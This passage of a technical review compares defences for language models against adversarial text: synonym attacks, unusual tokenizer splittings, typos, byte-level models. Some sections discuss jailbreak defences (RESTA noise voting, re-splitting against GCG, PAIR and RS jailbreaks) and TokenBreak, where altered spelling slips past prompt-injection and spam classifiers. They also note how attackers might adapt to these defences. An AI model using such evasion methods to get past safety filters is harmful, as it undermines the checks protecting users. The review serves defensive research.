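The phrase "plugged into" in Dong and colleagues' abstract makes that portability sound clearer than it is. In every frozen test, the downstream layers learned their task on top of the robust vectors. A finished classifier has learned to use the old vectors, and nothing in either method keeps the new ones in the same positions. The new vector for "dreadful" might lie where an LSTM trained on GloVe learned to treat words as neutral. MockingBERT can serve a finished classifier because it imitates the old vectors, but neither Dong and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tried putting their vectors into one. The vectors were also trained on the same IMDB reviews and labels as the new models, so the tests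 don't show that vectors trained on film reviews would protect a spam filter, for example.

### Synonyms outside the list

All these defences train on a list of permitted substitutes, and in the tests so far the attacker kept to that list or one like it. Yang and colleagues used four attacks with different search methods, but all four drew on the same eight neighbours per word. This may be why FTML's scores for a CNN on IMDB are so close (81.1, 81.4, 81.1 and 82.4 percent). Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's synonym set, and real attackers can use any thesaurus.

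FTML has no direct way to protect a pair of synonyms that its list omits. If the random draw includes the missing synonym, the loss pushes the two words apart. An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how much incomplete coverage can lower accuracy. When they added whole words to BERT's vocabulary to cover only the 30,000 most frequent words in the reviews, instead of 50,000, accuracy under PWWS fell from 81.2 to 64.7 percent. The attacker could still use words that the tokenizer split into pieces, and FTML had trained no vectors for those words.

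Recent tests of these defences are scarce. Bouri and Saoud include SEM and ASCC-defense in a comparison on smaller models, but the figures are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. Their results for BERT on IMDB are more informative. The attack in that test is TextFooler, another synonym attack, with its default settings instead of the eight-neighbour list. BERT scores 19.4 percent with ASCC-defense and 10.3 percent with no defence. *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2021) introduced a related method that trains on random points from the same kind of hull. That method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, scores 28.0 percent. FreeLB, which trains on small changes to the vectors without restricting them to synonyms, scores 29.0 percent.

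The 19.4 percent here is far below the 70.2 percent that Dong and colleagues measured for BERT. Unfamiliar substitutes are a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The attack is also different, and apparently so is the training, since clean accuracy is 87.8 percent here and was 77.5 percent in the original. A test that isolated the effect would keep the model and the attack fixed and change only the list of substitutes.

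Synonym substitution is still hard to handle when the attack is known. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition to detect machine-written text after various alterations. The two winning teams caught 97.7 percent of the machine-written texts overall, but synonym substitution was among the three hardest alterations, at 61.3 percent, even though the attack code was available. The entrants were building detectors, not testing robust embeddings, so this result suggests that the problem is hard but doesn't show how well SEM, ASCC or FTML work.

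A developer could respond with a longer list of synonyms, but this helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues varied $\delta$, the maximum distance between word vectors at which SEM counts words as synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose until $\delta$ reached 0.5 and then declined, because the clusters began to include words that were not synonyms.

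## Does it help to change only the splitting, or to add noise to the embeddings?

The defences described so far replace a model's vectors or rewrite the text before it reaches the model. A simpler option is to change only where the tokenizer splits the text, keeping the same vocabulary and embedding table. Most vocabularies allow many ways to split a string, as with Kudo's "Hello World", but a tokenizer normally produces only one, called the canonical splitting. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical splittings, so a different splitting can change their output.

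### Eleven ways to split "water"

Take an invented vocabulary with the five letters of "water", the pieces "wa", "at", "wat", "te" and "er", and the whole word. Let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to split the first $i$ letters, with $N(0)=1$. The last token $t$ of any such splitting has to end at letter $i$, so

$$N(i)=\sum_{t\text{ ends at }i}N(i-|t|)$$

where $|t|$ is the token's length. This gives one way to split "w", two for "wa", four for "wat" and six for "wate". The whole word has eleven: "r" can follow any of the six splittings of "wate", "er" can follow any of the four splittings of "wat", and "water" can stand alone. Ten such words in a row have $11^{10}$ splittings, or about 26 billion.

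Someone who types into a chat window can't choose among the possible splittings of a text, because the tokenizer always returns the canonical one. To exploit unusual splittings, an attacker has to feed token IDs to the model directly, for example by running a copy of it. Typos are a more common threat, and they also produce fragments. A model that has learned to handle fragments might therefore handle typos better, but that would need to be tested separately.

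### How much models depend on the usual splitting

Chat models can keep most of their performance when text is split more finely than usual. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks, randomly splitting the questions into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 percent. With text split into single characters, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent.

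This tolerance appears during instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Before that stage, models given text split into single characters produced near-gibberish such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues infer that models treat the fragments as misspellings. A model that has only learned to continue text imitates them, while an instruction-tuned model answers fluently whatever the question looks like.

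Sometimes a different splitting even works better than the default. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so "1000000" becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 percent without any training. This gain comes from correcting a poor default splitting, so we can infer little from it about attacks.

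The tolerance is also weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Random splittings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 23.8 percent, Qwen3-8B's by 11.4 percent and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9 percent. Most of the loss remained when the random splittings had nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical ones, so longer sequences can't fully explain the loss.

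### Training on random splittings

A developer can make a model less dependent on one splitting by varying the splitting during training. Kudo introduced this for Unigram tokenizers in 2018 as subword regularisation. Each time a sentence appears, the program draws one of its splittings at random, favouring the more probable ones. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita presented in 2020, does something similar for BPE by skipping each merge with a fixed probability, which leaves smaller pieces. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, recommend skipping 20 to 40 percent of merges when training an existing language model further, because higher rates produce sequences too unlike those from its earlier training.

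These methods were not primarily defences, but *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training also protects a model against random and adversarial splittings. The paper started from StochasTok (Sims and colleagues, 2026), which picks a canonical token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary tokens that spell the same string, and repeats. The setting $\alpha$ is the number of splits per canonical token, so a text of 100 canonical tokens gets 50 splits at $\alpha=0.5$.

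Steger and colleagues found two flaws in this procedure, and both appear with the "water" vocabulary. The word can be split into three pieces in four ways, but two rounds of StochasTok don't produce these splittings equally often.

| Splitting | Probability with StochasTok | Probability with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| wat, e, r | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| wa, t, er | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| w, at, er | 1/4 | 1/4 |
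| wa, te, r | 0 | 1/4 |

The first round can only split "water" into "wat" and "er". The second round splits one of these two pieces, chosen with equal probability. There is one way to split "er" and two ways to split "wat", so the first row comes up twice as often as each of the next two. The last row never comes up, because StochasTok would first have to produce "wate" or "ter", and neither is in the vocabulary.

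Their first replacement, StochasTok-Uni, draws the number of splits for each token as StochasTok does, then chooses uniformly among all splittings of the token with that number. Uniform-K chooses uniformly among all splittings of the whole text with a given total number of splits, and its pieces may cross the canonical token boundaries. Counts like $N(i)$ let the program do this without listing billions of candidates, because it can choose each token in proportion to the number of ways to complete the rest of the text.

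The main experiment fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The task, Language Game, consists of spelling questions, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The table shows the percent accuracy with canonical splittings and the change in percentage points when the questions are split randomly.

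| Splitting in fine-tuning | $\alpha$ | Canonical questions | Change with random splittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| canonical | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 1 | 95.0 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8 | +2.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary input hardly changes, and with one split per token it doesn't drop at all. The small gains in the last column are probably because Language Game's questions are about letters, which smaller pieces make visible, and this makes it a favourable test for finer splitting.

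Random splittings are a mild threat compared with those chosen by an attacker. In the attack, a program tries every splitting close to the current one, keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer, and repeats. This lowered the conventionally fine-tuned model's accuracy from 94 to 6.1 percent. The best Uniform-K model kept 69.6 percent, an upper bound on its robust accuracy. On CUTE, a second spelling test, a much smaller model trained with Uniform-K scored 43 percent when the search began from the canonical splitting and 38 percent when it began from a random one.

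An experiment by Steger and colleagues suggests that covering more of the possible splittings matters more than sampling them uniformly, although they recommend uniform sampling. The model resisted stronger attacks better when they let StochasTok also split tokens three ways, so that it could produce splittings like "wa, te, r". Sampling uniformly from StochasTok's original, smaller set of splittings brought no significant improvement.

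### Which gains need retraining

Applying random splittings from the start of training makes a model worse on canonical text. Steger and colleagues trained a model of 50 million parameters from scratch with $\alpha=0.5$ and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained conventionally. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 53.1 on canonical text, against 29.8 for the conventional model, and 30.3 on randomly split text, against 474.7. Accuracy on ARC-E, a set of school science questions, fell from 37.8 to 33.0 percent with canonical splittings and rose from 27.2 to 31.2 percent with random ones. The abstract's claim that such training "preserves accuracy" therefore holds for their fine-tuning results but not for pre-training. In pre-training, a model has to predict randomly split text as well as read it, whereas in fine-tuning the developer can vary how the question is split and keep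 the answer canonical.

The same small model provides the most direct evidence on typos. On the benchmark of Altıntaş and colleagues, with ordinary splittings, random pre-training raised accuracy on neighbouring-key errors from 29.3 to 41.5 percent. But it lowered accuracy on contractions from 58.5 to 41.5 percent, and the overall score fell from 37.5 to 36.2. The percentages are consistent with sets of about 41 questions, so the two large shifts amount to only five and seven answers. This is only weak evidence that practice with fragments helps against typos.

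Random splitting during pre-training adds to the benefit of using it in fine-tuning. When fine-tuned with Uniform-K on CUTE, the small model kept 43 percent under attack after conventional pre-training and 71 percent after pre-training with random splitting.

Splitting the examples in a prompt differently can give a model some protection without changing its weights. Steger and colleagues put five solved examples before each Language Game question for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Under attack, the model scored 18.8 percent when the examples were split canonically and 51.0 percent when StochasTok-Uni split them. The benefits were smaller on general benchmarks, with ten examples and questions split randomly rather than adversarially. Splitting the examples fully at random raised ARC-E accuracy from 71.3 to 75.2 percent, but on a commonsense test it lowered accuracy on canonically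 split questions from 68.3 to 62.3 percent.

The larger gains therefore come from training, and they seem to arise mostly in the layers after the embeddings. After fine-tuning on random splittings, the model produced more similar internal vectors for different splittings of the same word, especially in its deeper layers. The tokenizer returns to its canonical splitting when the model is used, so the defence adds no computation at that stage. Unlike MockingBERT's module, however, it can't be detached and moved to another model.

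Ghosh and Jyothi's fine-tuning results are less encouraging. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 1,116 English science questions, using up to 30 splittings of each, and tested it in all their languages. With the best mixture, accuracy rose from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on canonical questions and from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on randomly split ones. The relative loss from random splitting barely changed, from 8.5 percent before training to 8.6 percent after, though they call the training an effective mitigation. Training on thirty identical canonical copies of each question gave most of the improvement in accuracy but raised the relative loss to 9.4 percent. The two results can both be right, because Qwen3-8B had less to gain than the one-billion-parameter Llama, and a few science questions may not teach a model much about spelling.

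### A bound with a gap

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage for a transformer with one layer. If two token sequences for a text differ in at most $k$ tokens, the output changes by at most

$$\gamma=\sqrt{2}\,\lVert W\rVert\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2C_1C_2\sqrt{k}$$

Here $W$ is the embedding table, $d$ is the length of its vectors, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the size of the weights in the later layers. The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing a token changes one column by a vector of length $\sqrt2$, so $k$ replacements change the input by at most $\sqrt{2k}$. Multiplying this by $\lVert W\rVert$ gives a bound on the change in the embeddings, and the other factors bound how much the later layers can amplify that change. Changing four times as many tokens doubles the bound.

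The formula only weakly supports random splitting. Training affects it only through the size of the weights, and Steger and colleagues don't show that their training makes $\gamma$ smaller. The proof also compares sequences of equal length. Splitting "water" into "wat" and "er" adds a token and shifts every later one, so the proof doesn't properly cover the attack it is supposed to limit.

### New splittings for a finished model

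Other methods change the splitting when the model is used and leave the model as it is. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes tokens that BPE created only as intermediate steps toward longer tokens. The Qwen tokenizer, for instance, has a token for "includ", which rarely appears on its own because later merges turn it into "include" or "including". The model has seldom seen such tokens in training, but a misspelling can make them appear in the input.

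To find unwanted tokens, the program looks for tokens that nearly always end up inside longer ones and that have predictable neighbours. The second condition keeps useful pieces such as "re", which can precede almost anything. The program then breaks each unwanted token into its parts and merges again without it, so that "cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s". Sun and colleagues report that this improves results on misspelled text and preserves overall performance. Because the removed tokens are rare, the method leaves ordinary text mostly unchanged but can address only a small part of the typo problem.

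Randomly splitting text at the moment of use is a cruder defense. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) applied BPE-dropout to prompts for unchanged chat models to break up jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that, in tests on 59 small models, re-splitting reduced the average success of most jailbreaks to nearly 20 percent but also impaired the models' understanding of the prompts. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from models failing to understand the harmful request, and they would misread harmless requests too.

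*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) uses a second tokenizer instead of randomness. Altered spelling made some classifiers for spam, toxic comments and prompt injection (text meant to override a language model's instructions) miss texts they had previously caught, but the three classifiers with Unigram tokenizers missed none. Unigram compares complete splittings of a word by probability, so it more often keeps a familiar word whole.

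Their defence borrows this behaviour for classifiers built on WordPiece or BPE:

1. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text.
2. The program looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary and, if it is there, uses its ID.
3. If the piece is missing, the classifier's own tokenizer splits it further.
4. The unchanged classifier receives the resulting IDs.

Changing only the splitting can help when a space is missing. If Unigram splits "humannature" into "human" and "nature", BERT can use its normal vectors for both words. BERT's own tokenizer would treat "nature" as the continuation of a word, which has a different vector or no entry in the vocabulary.

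The next table shows the share of previously detected texts that got past each classifier after the attack, in percent.

| Classifier | Without translation | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, BPE | 2.09 | 0.00 |
| Spam, BPE | 4.28 | 4.08 |
| Toxicity, BPE | 25.26 | 18.88 |
| Prompt injection, WordPiece | 11.90 | 0.17 |
| Spam, WordPiece | 78.93 | 29.74 |
| Toxicity, WordPiece | 76.05 | 22.93 |
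| Mean | 33.09 | 12.63 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from WordPiece, where the average falls from 55.6 to 17.6 percent. For BPE it falls only from 10.5 to 7.7 percent, and the spam filter barely benefits.

Schulz and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with the translation in place. This is a serious omission because the classifier now receives unfamiliar splittings of ordinary text too. All their test texts were examples that the classifiers should flag, so the results don't measure false alarms. A translator that made a spam filter flag everything would score perfectly in this table. They also don't say whether they repeated the attack's search for weaknesses after adding the defence.

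### Noise and a majority vote

RESTA, the defence in Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, leaves the splitting alone and disturbs the vectors. A jailbreak that an attacker has tuned to one exact input may stop working after a small random change, while the general meaning of the prompt survives. RESTA works as follows:

1. The embedding layer converts the prompt to vectors as usual.
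2. The program makes ten copies and adds different random noise to the user's part of each. The developer's instructions stay free of noise.
3. The unchanged model proposes the next token for every copy, and the most common proposal wins.
4. The program adds the winning token, without noise, to all copies and repeats the vote.
5. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes its answer from the original vectors and the 20 chosen tokens.

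If seven copies propose "Sorry" and three propose "Sure", the answer starts with "Sorry". From the twenty-first token onwards, the model works from the undisturbed jailbreak again, so the method relies on models usually continuing as they began. Using the copies for only the first twenty tokens saves computation, although the model still has to process the prompt for every copy.

Hase and colleagues compared several kinds of noise. For a vector $e$, the simplest adds an independent random number to every entry, which gives $e+z$. "Hard directional" noise uses a single random number $z_1$:

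$$h(e)=e+z_1\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

This makes the vector longer or shorter without turning it, or reverses it if $z_1$ is negative enough. The idea is that the direction carries much of the meaning. A "soft" version scales the noise in each entry by the corresponding entry of the direction, and an "orthogonal" version adds noise only at right angles to $e$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength, but the same $\sigma$ has a different effect for each type of noise. Simple noise at 0.04 had roughly the same effect as hard noise at 1.2, because simple noise changes thousands of entries at once.

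The RESTA experiments used two chat models from 2023, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, and jailbreaks from three methods, GCG, PAIR and RS. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. IFEval is the share of prompts for which the model follows checkable instructions, such as a required word count. All results are percentages.

| Model and jailbreak | Noise | Jailbreak success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
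|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | none | 94 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | hard, $\sigma=0.8$ | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| | hard, $\sigma=1.0$ | 2 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | none | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | hard, $\sigma=0.4$ | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| | hard, $\sigma=1.0$ | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna, RS | none | 96 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | soft, $\sigma=1.5$ | 44 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2, RS | none | 69 | 51.0 | 38.3 |
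| | orthogonal, $\sigma=0.05$ | 0 | 48.9 | 36.8 |

How much usefulness the model loses depends heavily on the benchmark. At $\sigma=0.8$, Vicuna loses under four points on AlpacaEval but a third of its IFEval score. The noise apparently preserves the topic of a request but makes details such as "exactly 200 words" harder for the model to follow. At $\sigma=1.0$, the IFEval loss exceeds 40 percent, and nearly a third of the PAIR jailbreaks still succeed.

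Adding noise to the embeddings seems to work better than randomly changing characters. When Hase and colleagues kept the vote but changed characters instead of vectors, GCG still succeeded 44 percent of the time and the AlpacaEval score fell to 47.5. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that also changes random characters, reduced GCG's success to 7 percent, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 27.8.

The GCG result is the most striking, but it has limited practical value. GCG prompts contain strings that no person would write, and a filter for improbable text caught all of them while rejecting under 1 percent of ordinary prompts. The same filter did little against PAIR and RS, so RESTA's partial success there is more relevant. All the jailbreaks came from a public collection, and none was designed to get around RESTA. An adaptive attacker could search for prompts that still work when the vectors are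 noisy, and Hase and colleagues did not test the vote against such prompts.

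## What is gained by training a model around a robust front end?

MockingBERT, RESTA and the typo correctors all have to work with an existing model. A developer who trains the downstream layers from scratch can drop the subword vocabulary, and the new vectors don't have to resemble an existing model's embeddings. However, a model that has already been trained can't adopt such a front end without further training.

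### A word as 384 binary digits

Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, present a front end that Google developed for text classifiers. It computes one vector per word from the word's characters:

1. The program takes the first 16 characters of the word. Fewer than 5 percent of words are longer.
2. It replaces each character with its Unicode number. The letter "a", for example, is 97.
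3. It writes each number in binary with 24 digits, lowest digit first. For 97 this gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and then seventeen zeros.
4. It joins the digits of all 16 positions into one list of 384 zeros and ones.
5. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters turns this list into a vector of 256 numbers.

The first four steps need no training or vocabulary and work for any script, so no word is ever unknown. By comparison, an ordinary embedding table with 32,000 tokens and vectors of the same length has about 8 million parameters. Bursztein and colleagues also tried a shorter code with a single number per character, but networks did not seem able to learn from it.

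The binary code doesn't reflect what characters look like. "A" and "a" differ in one digit and "a" and "b" in two, but the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike differ in four. The small network therefore has to learn which characters people confuse.

### Pulling a word and its typos together

The network's training data starts with 88.8 million different words from 157 languages, plus a tenth as many random strings. A program makes 20 versions of each, 16 of them with up to four typos. The program uses 22 kinds of alteration, including deletions, swaps, neighbouring keys, lookalike symbols, punctuation and emoji.

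LOVE and MockingBERT learn to reproduce vectors from an existing table. RETVec has no such targets and uses pairwise metric learning, which considers only how close vectors are to each other. Every training batch contains two versions of each word. Let $s_i^+$ be the cosine similarity between the two versions of word $i$, and $s_{ij}$ its similarity to a different word $j$ in the batch. The loss for word $i$ is then

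$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{-\alpha(s_i^+-\lambda)}\right)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j}e^{\beta(s_{ij}-\lambda)}\Big)$$

with $\alpha=4$, $\beta=40$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The first term pulls the two versions together, and the second pushes other words away. If "nature" and "natuee" have a similarity of 0.9, the first term is about 0.05, and at 0.4 it is about 0.23. Because $\beta$ is large, the second term works almost like a threshold. A single other word adds practically nothing at a similarity of 0.3 but 0.20 at 0.7.

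RETVec's vectors represent a word's spelling, not its meaning. Its training doesn't bring "film" close to "movie", so RETVec offers no protection against synonym substitution, and the downstream layers have to learn what every word means. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors could not use RETVec's.

The fixed positions make some typos harder to handle than others. Swapping two neighbouring letters changes only two of the 16 positions, while deleting the "u" from "nature" also moves the "r" and the "e". Bursztein and colleagues found that deletions did the most damage and that the small network greatly reduced the effect of swaps. RETVec processes one word at a time, so "defini tely" becomes two unrelated vectors, as it does with LOVE.

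More powerful networks learned the training task better but weren't more accurate on product reviews. Adding transformer layers halved the training loss, from 0.0248 to 0.0120, but accuracy went from 92.9 to 92.7 percent.

### What the controlled tests show

Bursztein and colleagues compared front ends by training the same classifiers (an LSTM, a CNN and a small BERT) from scratch with each one. They used four datasets: AG News (news articles in four topics), Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews in six languages, and MASSIVE (short commands in 51 languages and 60 categories). The competing front ends were BPE, SentencePiece (another widely used subword tokenizer), FastText, and a plain table of whole words.

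On clean text, RETVec averages 88.0 percent, the whole-word table 87.1, SentencePiece 85.8 and BPE 84.4. So the claimed improvement of about 1 percent is RETVec's lead over the whole-word table, the simplest competitor, and its lead over the subword tokenizers is larger. Much of that larger lead comes from the multilingual datasets. FastText beats RETVec by 0.4 points on each of the two English datasets but scores only 16.7 percent on MASSIVE, perhaps because its vectors for different languages aren't compatible.

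The next table gives accuracy on AG News, averaged over the three classifiers, as the share of words with a random typo rises.

| Front end | No typos | 20% of words | 50% of words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 92.0 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 |
| SentencePiece | 91.8 | 89.9 | 82.8 | 51.5 |
| BPE | 91.6 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 46.3 |
| FastText | 92.8 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| RETVec without the small network | 91.0 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 68.5 |
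| RETVec | 92.6 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 81.2 |

Bursztein and colleagues describe RETVec as up to 15 percent more resilient when 20 percent of words have typos, but their detailed results show smaller gains over subword tokenizers. At that typo rate, RETVec's average over the four datasets is about 4 points above SentencePiece's and 5 above BPE's, and the largest gap on any dataset is 11.3 points, over BPE on MASSIVE. On AG News, RETVec's lead over SentencePiece passes 15 points only when 80 percent of words are misspelled. RETVec's average lead over FastText at the 20 percent rate is 14 points, but mostly because FastText fails on multilingual text even without typos. FastText, which builds vectors for unknown words from their substrings, does as well as RETVec on English text at that rate.

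RETVec's advantage is clearer when an attacker chooses the typos. These are the small BERT's accuracies on 1,000 AG News articles under three standard attacks, the last by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Front end | Clean | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Pruthi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 70.8 |
| BPE | 90.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 78.2 |
| FastText | 92.6 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 80.5 |
| RETVec without the small network | 93.0 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 82.2 |
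| RETVec | 93.7 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 84.6 |

On average, the attacks succeed against RETVec 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for FastText, 67.8 percent for BPE and 71.3 percent for SentencePiece. "Over 10 percent less susceptible" therefore understates the gain over subword tokenizers. The two harsher attacks still fool RETVec more than half the time, though synonyms probably account for some of TextBugger's success.

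The binary code with a classifier trained on clean text resists the attacks almost as well without the small network, the only part trained on typos. MockingBERT, by contrast, did not benefit from reading characters until its training data included misspellings. This is probably because MockingBERT learns to reproduce subword vectors, which change abruptly with the spelling, whereas replacing one letter changes at most 24 of the 384 digits in the binary code. The small network helps more when most words are misspelled, as the last column of the AG News table shows.

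The gain also depends on the classifier. With the CNN, BPE's accuracy is 31.8 percent under TextBugger and 43.5 percent under DeepWordBug, only 2.5 and 1.5 points below RETVec's. For the LSTM, the published figures for these two attacks are identical for all six front ends, which looks like a copying error. The attacks search for weaknesses in each defended model, but nobody designed them specifically to defeat RETVec. An attacker adapting to RETVec would concentrate on deletions and spaces.

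In a larger experiment, Bursztein and colleagues pre-trained three full-size BERT models, one with SentencePiece, one with RETVec and one with RETVec's binary code but not its small network. SentencePiece averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks, RETVec 79.1 and the binary code alone 79.4. After fine-tuning on AG News, the two RETVec models differed noticeably only when more than half of the words had typos. Bursztein and colleagues therefore recommend the binary code alone for pre-training large models.

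### Gmail's spam filter

Spam filtering is a more realistic test than AG News because spammers change their spelling to get past the filter. Bursztein and colleagues trained a version of a model from Gmail's spam filter with RETVec in place of SentencePiece, keeping everything else the same. At a threshold that flagged 0.80 percent of legitimate mail, the share of spam caught on an internal dataset rose by about 0.51 percent. They report that this gain was 38 percent of the spam the old model would have missed, and that the new model responded 30 percent faster.

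Google's security blog reports larger gains for the Gmail classifier: a 38 percent improvement in the spam detection rate, 19.4 percent fewer false positives, and 83 percent less use of its TPU chips. The 38 percent is probably the paper's 0.51-point improvement expressed as a share of the spam the old model missed. In that case, the old model missed about 1.3 percent of spam and the new one misses about 0.8 percent. The old model's detection rate would then have been 98.7 percent, which can't rise by 38 percent. The saving in computation isn't due to the front end alone, since Google says RETVec allowed it to use a smaller transformer.

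These are Google's figures about its own product. It has published neither the emails nor a breakdown by type of spam, so outsiders can't check the figures or tell how much of the gain comes from handling altered spelling. The figures do suggest that RETVec was practical at very large scale, which no test on AG News could establish.

Google has since stopped maintaining RETVec's public code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has a copy of the project page with a notice dated April 3, 2025 that the repository is archived. The notice has no information on whether Gmail still uses RETVec.

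### Characters alongside subwords

An earlier design, *CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020), keeps the subword tokens and adds character information. The paper motivates this by showing that after one random letter was deleted from each noun in a news dataset, BERT's tokenizer split 78 percent of the nouns into completely different pieces. CharBERT has two channels. One contains BERT's usual token vectors. In the other, a recurrent network reads all the characters of the text and builds a second vector for each token from the network's states at the token's first and last characters. A small module mixes the two channels after every transformer layer.

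CharBERT starts from BERT's weights, adds 5 million parameters, and trains further on Wikipedia. For 15 percent of the words, a program drops, adds or swaps inner letters, and the character channel learns to predict the original word. On QNLI, CharBERT raised accuracy on misspelled text from BERT's 63.4 percent to 80.1 percent, and on clean text from 90.7 to 91.7 percent. An adversarially trained BERT without the character channel reached 75.8 percent on the misspelled text, so most of the gain may come from training on typos. Because the channels exchange information after every layer, a developer can't detach the character channel and use it with another model.

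### Language models that read bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. A language model that reads bytes needs no subword vocabulary, but its sequences are at least four times as long as those of a subword model. Recent designs reduce the computation this requires by grouping bytes into patches. A small encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

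Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, place the patch boundaries where the text is hard to predict. A separate small language model estimates the probability $p$ of each possible next byte $v$, and the program computes the entropy:

$$H(x_i)=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

In the simplest version, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is its own patch, and the rest of the name forms a single patch because it is easy to guess. Unlike subword tokens, patches don't come from a fixed list, and the encoder can still access every byte in them.

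H-Net, the model from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. It projects the encoder's output at each byte into vectors $q_t$ and $k_t$ and compares neighbours:

$$p_t=\frac12\left(1-\frac{q_t^{\top}k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

H-Net places a boundary wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5, meaning that the two vectors point in clearly different directions. It often places a boundary between two words even when the space between them is missing, which could help against attacks that join words. The strongest version repeats the grouping in a second stage, which combines patches into longer ones.

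Both teams used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage, and altered the text in five ways. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each byte model is paired with a subword model trained with matched data and computation. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 16 times as much data as the other two 8B models.

| Alteration | Subword, 8B | BLT, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Subword, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.6B |
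|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| all capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| capitals with spaces between | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| average of the five | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 40.9 |

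(Pagnoni and colleagues print an average of 64.3 for their model, but its five results average 65.1, which also fits the 8-point lead they describe.)

Reading bytes clearly helps, and H-Net benefits even without training on misspelled text. The robustness score, which measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains when the text is altered, is 22.2 for the smaller subword model and 42.8 for H-Net. But H-Net's largest gains by far are on capital letters, which a developer could handle more easily by converting the input to lower case. On dropped characters, the alteration most like a typo, each byte model leads its subword counterpart by only about 4 points, and part of that lead is already present on clean text.

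Llama 3.1 nearly matches BLT, so more training data can make up for much of the disadvantage of subword tokens. None of the five alterations depends on the model's responses, and neither team tested an attacker who searches for the most damaging changes.

The robustness score can also make a weak model look better than it is. A plain byte-level transformer without patches scored 36.9 and a subword model with the same training budget scored 20.2, but their average accuracies on altered text were practically the same (30.7 and 30.9 percent). The byte model kept a larger share of its advantage over chance only because its accuracy on clean text was lower to begin with (40.5 percent against 54.5).

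### Why text generation makes conversion harder

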